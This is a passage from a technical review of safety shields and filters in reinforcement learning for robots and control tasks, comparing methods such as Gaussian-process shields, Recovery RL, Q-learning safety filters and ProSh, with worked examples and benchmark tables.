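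The method still requires prior knowledge, because engineers have to supply the backup controller and its invariant set. A2C trains the task policy without the shield, on short sequences simulated by the Gaussian process. A sequence ends when it becomes unsafe, which discourages unsafe behavior but gives the policy no information about where the backup controller will take over.

The shield tolerates a risk of 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 0.02 over an episode of 200 steps. Goodall therefore gives a theoretical safety probability of at least 98 per cent for most tasks. The derivation has a gap, however. It assumes that each ellipsoid contains 99.99 per cent of the outcomes, but it sets the size with a formula for a single variable. For the four variables of a cart-pole, an ellipsoid of the size used contains only about 99.4 per cent. (The real risk may be much lower, since a state outside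 the ellipsoid can still be safe.)

Goodall compared the shield with MPS, DMPS, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of PPO on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. MPS and DMPS ran on an easier version of the tasks, with known dynamics and no noise. CPO and PPO had neither a model nor a backup controller. The table shows average returns at the end of training and, as percentages, the estimated probabilities of staying safe. These probabilities were 100 per cent for all three shields.

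| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (100%) | 188.0 (91.0%) |
| Cart-pole, harder | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (100%) | 32.9 (100%) |
| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
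| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (90.0%) | 33.4 (14.8%) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92.4%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Road, one dimension | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Road, two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (96.9%) | 24.1 (7.3%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The Gaussian-process shield did allow some violations early in training, before its model was accurate.

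In the two cart-pole tasks, the loss of reward depends on whether the backup controller's goal matches the reward. In the balancing task, the agent earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. The backup controller also balances the pole, so its interventions don't reduce the reward. In the harder task, the agent earns 1 only when the cart reaches a target velocity of 0.1, according to the main text, or a position of at least 0.1, according to the appendix. The backup controller works against either version of this reward because it steers the cart back to the centre and stops it there.

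The constraint itself probably reduces reward only slightly in the harder task. The cart may move up to 2.4 from the centre in either direction, so it could roll slowly or balance to one side without danger. If so, most of the gap between the shields and CPO must come from the shields' strictness or from poor learning. CPO's measured safety of 98 per cent equals the level guaranteed for the shield in Goodall's theory, although CPO has no such guarantee and does not prevent violations during training. The ranking of the three shields is less certain, because their standard errors range from 10 to 23.

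In the mountain-car task, a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. The only danger is a wall on the left. The agent earns 100 at the top and loses a little reward for using the engine. The Gaussian-process shield earned the highest reward of the five methods, 91.3, probably because the wall limits only the end of the backward swing. Its lead over MPS is within MPS's standard error of 8.2, but its lead over DMPS is clear.

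The obstacle tasks are a better example of lost reward. Reaching the goal earns 30 and the rest depends on progress towards it, so a safe detour should earn almost as much as the direct route. On the third task, Lagrangian PPO earned 33.4 but was almost always unsafe, while the Gaussian-process shield earned 4.7. The backup controller there only brakes, so it can prevent a collision but cannot steer the agent around the obstacle.

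### A robot that never used its own policy

The shield intervened at every step on the one-legged hopping robot, which had three motors and 11 observed variables. The robot earned 1 for each step it stayed upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. Its return was exactly 1,000 in episodes of 1,000 steps, so it collected the full reward for staying upright and no net bonus for moving.

Goodall attributes this to the backup controller's tiny invariant set. The controller came from a linear approximation of the robot's dynamics around an upright pose. To find the set, Goodall enlarged an ellipsoid around that pose step by step and tested each size with 256 simulated runs. The test failed after three enlargements. Hopping takes the robot far outside the set, so the shield classified almost every state as unrecoverable.

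The agent therefore learned nothing useful about hopping. Its policy network still trained inside the Gaussian process, but the robot carried out only the backup controller's actions. The new data covered little except standing, so the model probably stayed uncertain about anything else, which would have kept the shield strict. The perfect safety score and the return of 1,000 both came from the backup controller. This is the extreme case of reward lost to a strict shield, because no task policy could have earned more with this shield in place.

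Goodall also reports that checking actions on the cart-pole took 1.7 seconds with a 20-step horizon, which would be too slow to balance a real pole.

### Adjusting a navigation shield

A shield whose fixed settings make it too strict may do better if it can adapt them. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024) tried this for wheeled robots in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They started from an optimisation-based shield that plans a short trajectory and treats a minimum distance from the four nearest obstacles as a hard constraint. When several obstacles are nearby, its solver often finds no solution.

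The dynamic version accounts for obstacles through penalties in the objective. It minimises the sum of the difference from the proposed action, a penalty of ω/distance for each obstacle, and a small penalty for later movements. A second learning agent, the supervisor, sets the four obstacle weights ω and two weights for matching the proposed forward and turning speeds. This makes the shield more flexible, but it no longer has a hard limit on distance.

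The supervisor receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. At all other steps its reward is

−(distance to the nearest obstacle) × ‖a − ã‖².

If the squared correction is 0.25, the supervisor loses 0.5 reward when it is 2 metres from an obstacle but only 0.05 at 0.2 metres. It therefore learns to leave the task policy's actions unchanged in open space and to correct them near obstacles.

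Dawood and colleagues trained all agents for a million steps in three simulated environments with randomly placed obstacles, with three training runs each. In the two harder environments, which had L-shaped walls, the fixed shield had no collisions but reached the fewest goals of any method. The dynamic shield reached more goals than the fixed shield and had almost no collisions, while some agents without a shield collided up to 200 times. Unconstrained SAC reached the most goals.

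The main score, goals divided by collisions, makes the dynamic shield's advantage hard to interpret. Zero collisions count as one to avoid division by zero. A shield with 1,000 goals and no collisions would therefore score 1,000, while one with 3,000 goals and two collisions would score 1,500. Whether the second is better depends on how harmful a collision is.

Giving the supervisor information about the goal, and a reward for reaching it, led to more collisions. Dawood and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real wheeled robot, which drove to several goals. The obstacle weights rose as the robot approached obstacles, but the demonstration was short and they reported no success rates.

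### A filter that relaxes as its model improves

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that stopped the hopping robot, a permitted region that never grows. The method needs no backup controller. It learns a safety filter inside a model of the system, unlike methods that learn a recovery policy without a model.

The model consists of seven neural networks, and the method treats it as certain where their predictions agree. The filter has to keep the system safe and within the region where the model is certain. The agent then collects new data with the filter active, the model improves, and that region expands. In the next round, the method trains a less restrictive filter.

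In each state, the filter outputs a vector u that defines a boundary between allowed and blocked actions, and it projects blocked proposals onto that boundary. For a single action between −1 and 1 and a positive u, the rule is

a ≥ 2u − 1.

With u = 0.25, the filter allows actions from −0.5 upward, which is three quarters of the range, and with u = 0.75 it allows only the top quarter. During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for every step in the safe and certain region and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. A separate penalty on the size of u discourages unnecessary restrictions. Without this penalty, the cart-pole filter still worked but the agent earned less reward, which is direct evidence that excess strictness reduced the reward.

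Both test tasks were simulations, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without dropping its pole. In the other, a two-legged robot had to walk without falling or jumping too high. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods, and at most one per run on the cart-pole. It earned more reward than the other safe-learning methods on the cart-pole and about the same as a Lagrangian version of PPO on the walking robot. A similar model-based agent without a filter earned more reward than the method on both tasks.

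The failure counts exclude the initial data collection. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for the walking robot, using noisy controllers and no safety constraints. The other methods had a warm-up of the same length before the count began. On a real robot, failures in this phase could cause damage, unless engineers already had suitable logs to use instead.

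The filter also remained stricter than necessary. In tests on the cart-pole, the model was accurate throughout the region the method treated as certain, but the accurate region was considerably larger. The region treated as certain expanded enough for the agent to reach a goal well outside the initial data. On the walking robot, it expanded less and returns stagnated, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exploring a system with 17 state variables.

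## Learned safety critics: a surgical robot and a soft robotic limb

Most of the shields so far need a model of the system or a backup controller that an engineer has designed. Both are hard to obtain for a robot that works from camera images or has a body of soft silicone. A safety critic can instead learn from recorded violations, and the shield intervenes when the critic's risk estimate crosses a threshold. (SMAC also has a safety critic, but uses it to train the modulator's corrections, with no threshold.)

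### Learning to predict a violation

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic with a signal c, which is 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

This is the usual rule for learning Q-values, with violations in place of rewards. The factor 1 − c ends the sum at the first violation, because the episode stops there. With γ_risk = 1, the result would be the probability of ever violating the constraint, while a lower γ_risk gives less weight to later violations.

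In the surgical robot experiment, γ_risk was 0.55 and the shield intervened above a threshold of 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in k steps has a value of 0.55ᵏ, which is 0.0503 for five steps and 0.028 for six, so the shield first intervenes five steps ahead. If the probability of collision is only 50 per cent, it first intervenes three steps ahead, so a threshold of 0.05 is very different from a 5 per cent limit on risk.

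Raising γ_risk gives earlier warnings, but if it is too high, the critic assigns high risk to so much of the state space that it barely distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones.

### A task policy and a recovery policy

Recovery RL trains a task policy on reward alone and a recovery policy to minimise the critic's risk estimate. When the estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The critic learns from the actions the robot executes, so its estimates take into account that the recovery policy may prevent a violation.

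One version of the recovery policy learns directly from the critic. Another plans with a learned model of the dynamics, so it is not strictly model-free.

The critic needs examples of violations before it can prevent any, so Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrained it and the recovery policy on recorded data. For the surgical robot, they placed the instrument's tip at random positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. This produced 6,000 transitions, of which 649 contained violations. The recordings do not have to show how to complete the task, but someone has to cause collisions without doing lasting damage.

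In a simulated task in which a robot had to pull out one block without toppling the others, performance was much worse without pretraining. Switching off all later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less harm. The standard dataset for this task had 20,000 transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

After an intervention, the task policy learns from the action it proposed, paired with the reward and next state that followed the recovery action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, by contrast, the off-policy algorithm TD3 did about equally well with proposed and executed actions. The tasks may explain this difference. A hovering drone has little to gain from unsafe actions, but the direct way to grasp a block can topple its neighbours, and an agent that never learns what happens when it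 proposes such a grasp can keep proposing it.

As with SMAC, the corrections change during training, so convergence is not guaranteed.

### Results in simulation and on the surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. Four were navigation tasks, one of which used image observations, and two involved extracting a block. The comparison methods trained a single policy for both reward and safety, for example with a Lagrangian penalty. Every method with a safety critic received the same recorded data.

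The main score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to both counts. Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the next best method. When violations are rare, one or two can change this ratio greatly, as with the similar score that Dawood and colleagues used.

Recovery RL also compared well on the separate counts. It was among the safest methods on every task, and its success rate matched or exceeded that of the next best method on every task except the block task with a second arm moving through the workspace. On both block tasks, the recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than the one that learned directly from the critic.

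The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. The robot had to move the tip of its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only overhead camera images of 48 × 64 pixels. Over three training runs per method, Recovery RL was generally safer and more successful than unconstrained SAC and a Lagrangian version, and its score was about three times as high. Unconstrained SAC made no progress from the harder of the two starting positions, so the shield probably helped learning here by preventing collisions that would have ended the episode.

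Thananjeyan and colleagues also counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The figures below are for the version that learns directly from the critic.

| Task | Violations during recovery |
|---|---|
| Block extraction | 95% |
| Maze | 83% |
| Maze from images | 72% |
| Block extraction with moving arm | 55% |
| Surgical robot | 0% |

In the first tasks, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avoid it or took over too late. On the surgical robot, the critic had rated the action as safe before every violation, so the task policy was still in control and a better recovery policy would not have prevented those collisions.

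### A reward that puts the threshold at zero

Thananjeyan and colleagues had to tune the threshold for each task. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, designed a safety reward for which the correct threshold is, in theory, always zero. At each step, a separate safety agent receives

- a reward l(s) between 0 and 1 while the system is outside the unsafe region, with higher values further from danger
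- a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)) for entering the unsafe region at step t of the episode
- a penalty of 1 for each step inside it.

The growing penalty solves a problem with irrecoverable states, from which no action can prevent a violation. With a fixed penalty, discounting can make such a state look safe if the violation is far enough away. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step until the violation. The table compares the state's total value under a fixed penalty of 100 and under the growing penalty. Both values count from the start of an episode and leave out the small penalties after entry.

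| Steps until violation | Value with fixed penalty | Value with growing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −80.9 | −90.4 |
| 100 | 26.8 | −36.6 |
| 200 | 73.2 | −13.4 |

The growing penalty cancels the discount exactly, so a violation always subtracts 100 from the discounted total. The rewards before the violation add up to less than 100, so the total stays negative. If the agent can stay safe from a state, it collects only positive rewards, so the state's value is above zero. The penalty grows without limit as an episode gets longer, reaching about 15,200 after 500 steps, so training needs a maximum episode length.

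The filter executes the proposed action if its safety value is above the threshold ε. Otherwise, it executes the action with the highest safety value. Sue and colleagues prove that if the safety values are exact and ε = 0, the filter never lets the system leave the set of safe states.

Learned values are inexact, so in practice ε may have to be higher. Raising ε shrinks the region in which the task policy is in control, because states further from danger have higher values. The replacement action can also reduce reward, because it is the action with the highest safety value and may take the system much further from danger than necessary. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can cause a deadlock when safety and the task strongly conflict.

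### From a simulated car to a soft limb

The first test used a double integrator, a point that moves along a line with an acceleration the agent controls. The point had to stay within 2 metres of the centre and below 3 metres per second, with an acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared. The exact safe set is known for this system, and the learned set with ε = 0 lay entirely inside it, so the filter was somewhat too strict but treated no unsafe state as safe.

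In the second test, a simplified car moving at 1.2 metres per second had to reach a goal without entering a circular region in the middle of the area. The direct route led through that region. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Lagrangian with decreasing penalty | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Safety filter, ε = 67.38 | 7.08 | 100% |
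| Lagrangian | 2.84 | 100% |
| Reward penalty | −2.10 | 100% |

Of the three methods with no violations, the filter had the highest return, but this was only 15 per cent of the unconstrained return. Part of this loss comes from the constraint itself, because part of the goal is out of bounds. The goal is a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres, centred 0.2 metres from two edges of the permitted area. The high threshold also reduced the return. When Sue and colleagues varied ε, higher values gave more safety and less reward.

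The training procedure may explain some of the remaining loss. The safety agent and the task policy learn from the same episodes, but the filter corrects actions only during testing. The task policy therefore never learns to work with the filter, and nothing prevents violations during training. The separation also lets the filter protect other policies. Every test episode was safe with policies trained by DDPG or TD3, and even with random actions, while 98.8 per cent were safe with PPO.

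The hardware test used a silicone limb with four metal coils that contract when an electric current heats them. The controller can heat the coils but has to wait for them to cool, so the limb responds slowly and is hard to model. The best simulator Sue and colleagues could train from random movements had a typical error of about 15 degrees. They trained the filter in this simulator to keep the limb's bend below 30 degrees, so the error was half the permitted range.

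The task policy was a fixed sequence of heating commands that would have traced a diamond. With the filter, the limb stayed within its limit throughout the recorded movements. This required raising the threshold ε from 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative, since no state could have a value above 100 with γ = 0.99. The experiment shows that a high threshold can make up for a poor simulator, but the task had no reward, so the experiment could not measure the filter's effect on it.

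### Misses and false alarms

A safety critic can make two kinds of error. If it rates a dangerous action as safe (a miss), the system may violate a constraint. If it rates a safe action as dangerous (a false alarm), the shield intervenes for no reason and the agent may lose reward. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the shield blocks every action with an estimated risk above the threshold:

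| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Correct interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 270 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 45 | 80 |

With the lower threshold, 74 per cent of interventions are unnecessary. This share rises as the policy improves, because it proposes fewer dangerous actions. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the share would be about 97 per cent.

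Ju and colleagues measured both kinds of error for their four-legged robot's critic. In training, they give distant failures less weight because they are harder to predict. Failures become rare as the policy improves, so the team keeps unsafe examples in a separate memory and draws 80 per cent of each training batch from it.

Ju and colleagues compared this critic with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls. Under random pushes on flat ground, their critic missed 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes, while SafeFall missed 16.8 per cent. But it raised false alarms in 7.4 per cent of safe episodes, compared with 1.6 per cent for SafeFall. It warned 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a failure, compared with 12 steps for SafeFall. The ranking was the same on uneven ground. The exact error rates are doubtful, though, because they also report an accuracy of only 62 per cent for both methods, and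 error rates this low would imply a much higher accuracy.

In another version, the critic rated the next state predicted by a standard simulator, and relying on this model caused some false alarms. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the critic's safety estimate once fell to about 0.5 while the robot was in little danger, and the shield corrected the action unnecessarily. The version that learned directly from states and actions handled pushes better, but the simulator-based version did better when action noise was frequent.

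Both kinds of error are more likely in situations that were rare in the training data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore extends Recovery RL with a critic that estimates both the risk and its own uncertainty. A recovery policy takes over if either estimate exceeds its threshold. This is more cautious than the shield of Ju and colleagues, which makes smaller corrections when its critics disagree. The recovery policy learns from recordings of a person steering the robot away from near-failures.

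In two simulated tasks and a real task where a robot arm inserted a USB plug, SEVI had 13.4 to 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than recovery-based methods without the uncertainty estimate. It also had the highest final success rate, so the extra interventions did not prevent the agent from learning the tasks. Unlike Recovery RL, SEVI trains the task policy on the executed transitions, so relabelling is not always essential. This may be because SEVI's task policy also learns from demonstrations.

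### Choosing a threshold from data

Engineers can choose a threshold that limits how often dangerous actions pass the filter, even if the critic is poor. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets the threshold using dangerous actions the critic has not trained on. With 199 such actions and a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is their tenth-lowest danger score. A new dangerous action then has at most a 5 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold and passing.

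A worse critic has the same limit on misses but usually blocks more safe actions. Some of these false alarms are unavoidable if the filter's input does not distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues group the recorded situations and actions by how similar their filter inputs are. If 15 per cent of the safe examples share a group with a dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per group has to block at least those safe examples to block every dangerous one.

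In a comparison of three ways of processing camera images for a navigation task, all at the same permitted miss rate, a separate network trained only on safety labels produced the least overlap between safe and dangerous examples. The filter that used this network blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. The earlier filter lost reward partly because its image processing had discarded information about danger.

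The limit on misses holds only if the dangerous actions the policy proposes come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. As the policy learns, it proposes different actions, so the calibration can become outdated. Calibration also doesn't correct the critic itself. *AnySafe* (2025) notes that errors in a learned safety value can remain after calibrating the threshold that defines failure. *FAITH* (2026), a method for humanoids, treats its safety critic as a practical estimate without a formal guarantee.

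### A budget limited by the critic's error

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) derives a limit on cost that depends directly on the critic's accuracy. Like the later robust shield for finite environments, ProSh, the paper's shield, adds the remaining risk budget to the state, but it needs no model. The task policy also proposes how much of the budget to allow for each possible action. A backup critic estimates the lowest cost still achievable after each action, and a backup policy chooses the action with the lowest estimate.

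ProSh changes the probabilities of actions instead of blocking individual ones. Suppose the budget is 0.5, and a risky action costs 1 and earns 1 while a safe action costs and earns nothing. A shield that enforced the budget in every run would block the risky action, and the agent would earn nothing. If the policy proposes the risky action with a probability of 80 per cent, its expected cost is 0.8. ProSh hands control to the backup policy with probability

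λ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0) = 0.375.

The agent then takes the risky action with a probability of 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which uses the whole budget and earns an average reward of 0.5. Because the budget limits only the average cost, half of the runs still incur a cost of 1.

If the backup critic's estimates are never wrong by more than Δ, the expected cost is at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c),

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. With a budget of 10, γ_c = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 30. To keep the excess below 1, the critic's largest error would have to be below 0.005. This has to hold for every state and action, which is practically impossible to check in a continuous environment. The proof that the shield also preserves the best possible reward covers only deterministic environments.

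The results on six simulated tasks, with three runs each, were better than the bound suggests:

- On two running robots with speed limits, ProSh stayed within its budget throughout training. On one of them, a version of PPO that also tracks its remaining budget was equally safe and earned more.
- On two tasks that involved driving in circles, ProSh met the budget after a short initial phase. The other safe method earned less.
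- On two tasks with a goal and hazards, ProSh's average cost was within the budget but some runs exceeded it. It earned less than two methods that broke the limit more often, while the only consistently safe method earned almost nothing.

### A learned filter that can be verified

A neural network's safety is hard to prove because its decisions follow no simple rule. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter the mathematical form of a predictive safety filter with linear constraints. PPO learns these constraints by trial and error, so training needs no model. The reward penalises violations and changes to the proposed action.

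After training, a separate optimisation problem tests whether, from every safe state and for any proposed action, the filter keeps the next state safe. If the test succeeds, the filter keeps the system safe indefinitely. Although the learning is model-free, the test needs the system's exact dynamics, which must be linear. It also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem completely, whereas the fast version stops after about ten iterations.

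Yin and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated cart-pole by adding noise to a conventional controller's actions. The table shows the percentage of steps with violations over 100 episodes.

| Task and noise level | No filter | Predictive filter | Ordinary neural network | Learned constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, 5 | 78.7% | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Balancing, 8 | 85.3% | failed | 9.6% | 0% |
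| Tracking, 5 | 23.3% | 68.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Tracking, 8 | 97.3% | failed | 0.7% | 0% |

The learned filter was the only one with no violations in any of the four tests, and it needed about 36 times fewer calculations per step than the predictive filter. But the cart-pole's dynamics are nonlinear, so the certificate does not cover them. The predictive filter was also at a disadvantage because it used a linear approximation of the dynamics.

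Both filters prevented all violations on a system of four connected water tanks, for which the linear model was suitable. With an accurate model, the conventional predictive filter changed the controller's actions much less than the learned filter did. At the highest noise level, the corrections added up to 9.3 for the predictive filter and 25.3 for the learned one.

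## A theorem on filtering without loss, and a quadruped game

A shield can reduce reward by blocking safe actions or by making learning harder. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy trained with a safety filter achieves as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the filter intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe.

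### The perfect filter

The theorem concerns tasks with failure states that the agent must never enter, not even with a small probability. The largest safe set, Ω*, contains all the states from which the agent can avoid them forever. This set is like the winning region of a logic-based shield. An action is safe if every state that can follow it lies in Ω*.

A perfect filter always executes a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. It may replace an unsafe action with any safe one, so both projection and a backup controller can qualify.

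Suppose a robot can be at its base, on a ledge or at the foot of a cliff, which is the failure state. At the base it can stay and earn 1, or climb to the ledge and earn nothing. On the ledge it can stay and earn 3, return to the base and earn nothing, or jump, which earns 50 once and nothing afterwards. The discount factor is 0.9. Ω* contains the base and the ledge, and jumping is the only unsafe action.

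The best safe plan is to climb to the ledge and stay there. This is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 from the ledge and 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the base. A perfect filter replaces jumping with returning. With this filter, proposing to stay on the ledge is worth 30, while proposing to return or jump is worth 0.9 × 27 = 24.3, because the robot returns in both cases. The filter only adds a second way to choose an existing safe action, so the best value is still 30.

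The general proof uses the same idea. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a. The best value behind the filter satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) takes only safe values, because the filter executes nothing else. It also takes every safe value, because the filter leaves safe actions alone. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions, which defines the best safe value. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal everywhere in Ω*.

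The policy's return behind the filter is the return of the executed actions, so a policy within ε of the best return behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe return.

### How the result can fail

The loss from strictness (J_con − J_shield) is zero for a perfect filter but not for an over-strict one, even if the over-strict filter prevents every failure. In the example, a filter could treat only the base as safe. This smaller set is also invariant, because the robot can stay at the base forever, but the filter would block climbing.

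| Filter | Where the robot can go | Best return from the base |
|---|---|---|
| None | Base, ledge and cliff foot | 45 |
| Perfect | Base and ledge | 27 |
| Over-strict | Base | 10 |

The constraint itself takes away 18 points, and the theorem gives no way to recover them. The strict filter takes away another 17, which no amount of training behind it can recover.

The result also requires learning to find the global optimum. A robot that never tries the ledge earns 10 even with the perfect filter, so its return alone would not show whether the filter or the learning was at fault. Oh and colleagues confirm that convergence guarantees still hold with a fixed filter, but deep reinforcement learning usually has no such guarantees.

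The agent must also use the same filter during and after training. Suppose the training filter had replaced jumping with staying. Proposing to jump would then be worth 30, the same as proposing to stay, and the robot might learn to always propose jumping when on the ledge. If the filter were removed after training, the robot would jump. If it were swapped for another perfect filter that replaced jumping with returning, the robot would climb and return forever and earn nothing.

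Finally, the agent has to start inside Ω*, which can be empty, for example if gusts of wind could push a drone any distance with some tiny probability.

### Tests with approximate filters

Computing Ω* exactly is impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated two-wheeled car with 40 or 72 observed variables. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

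Both filters used a safety critic and a fallback policy learned in simulation. The value-based filter overrode an action when the critic rated it unsafe. The rollout-based filter worked like model predictive shielding, giving the fallback policy up to 100 simulated steps to bring the car safely to a near stop.

The rollout-based filter had no violations over five training runs per task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation or an SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. In the Goal task, both filtered agents matched SAC's final return. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and got a clearly higher return than the others.

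These results fit the theorem but test it only loosely, because the best safe return is unknown for both tasks. The rollout-based filter is stricter than a perfect one because it relies on a single fallback policy. In the Circle task, the agent with the value-based filter must have fallen short of the best safe return, since the agent with the rollout-based filter earned more without any violations.

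The comparison also leaves out the training of the filters' safety policies, which took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the task policies. The violation counts cover only the task policies' training.

### A barrier function made of Q-values

The value-based filter waits until the last moment and then switches to its fallback policy, which can make control jerky. *Safety with Agency*, by Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), introduces a smoother filter that needs no model of the system. It starts from a safety margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in failure states. The safety Q-value of an action is the smallest margin that will occur if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

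Q_safe(s, a) = min{ g(s), max Q_safe(s′, a′) }.

The safety value V_safe(s) is the highest Q_safe available in state s. The filter finds the action nearest to the proposal that satisfies

Q_safe(s, a) ≥ κV_safe(s), with κ between 0 and 1.

This limits how fast the safety value can fall, as a control barrier function does. An ordinary barrier filter needs a model to predict how its function will change, but here a critic trained from experience estimates Q_safe directly.

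Suppose V_safe is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.75, so the limit is 0.6 metres. The filter accepts an action with a Q_safe of 0.7 and corrects one with a Q_safe of 0.3, even though the system could still stay safe after the second action. Only κ = 0 gives a perfect filter, even when the Q-values are exact. A higher κ makes interventions gentler by also changing some safe actions.

In a study with 83 people in a car-racing simulator, Oh and colleagues compared this filter with one that used the same critic but took over at the last moment. Drivers felt more in control and more satisfied with the smoother filter, which was at least as safe.

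*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to disturbances. During training, a second policy observes the controller's action and chooses the disturbance that lowers the safety value most. The filter then requires the action to satisfy the condition under the worst disturbance this second policy can find.

They tested it on a simulated Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, while the adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons of force. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent without a filter, 38 per cent with last-moment switching and 100 per cent with the barrier filter. Last-moment switching also caused chattering, which often kept the robot from moving forward.

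In theory, the last-moment filter should reduce reward less because it is less restrictive. With a learned critic, however, waiting until the edge of the safe set leaves no margin for error in the critic's estimates. The theorem supports using the most permissive filter available, but doing so therefore requires care when the filter is only approximate.

### Two robots and a touchdown line

An opponent makes the problem harder because it can deliberately drive a robot into danger. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied a game in which two Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. The first to reach the other's touchdown line wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster is considered to have caused the collision.

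In such a game, the best policy depends on the opponent, so Wu and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. A policy's exploitability, which is zero at an equilibrium, is how far the best possible opponent can push its result below the value of the game, the result that perfect play guarantees.

The definition of a safe action also becomes stricter, because the action must keep the robot in its largest safe set whatever the opponent does. Wu and colleagues prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies.

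The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. A perfect filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game. This contradicts the assumption that the filtered game was at an equilibrium.

The theorem does not cover reckless opponents. An attacker might sprint along the edge of the field, where a perfectly timed move by the defender would make the attacker lose. This sprint does not meet the definition of a safe action, but the attacker can still win if the defender does not find the right move.

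### Training inside the filtered game

Wu and colleagues' method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a safety critic and a fallback policy against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The resulting filter searches for the action closest to the proposed one among those that meet the Q-value barrier condition. If it finds none, it uses the fallback policy.

The filter then becomes part of the simulator. Two task policies learn with a version of PPO, mostly by playing each other and partly by playing earlier versions of themselves. They receive no information about the filter and no penalty when it corrects their actions, but its effects on the game are part of their training.

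The asymmetric game has an attacker, who must reach a line in time, and a defender. For comparison with S2C, Wu and colleagues trained four other agents without its filter. One agent's episodes ended at a violation, one received a penalty for each violation, and the other two used constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian version of PPO. They also tested each of the four with the filter added after training, for eight baselines in total. They trained each method five times and ran 3,900 trials per pairing.

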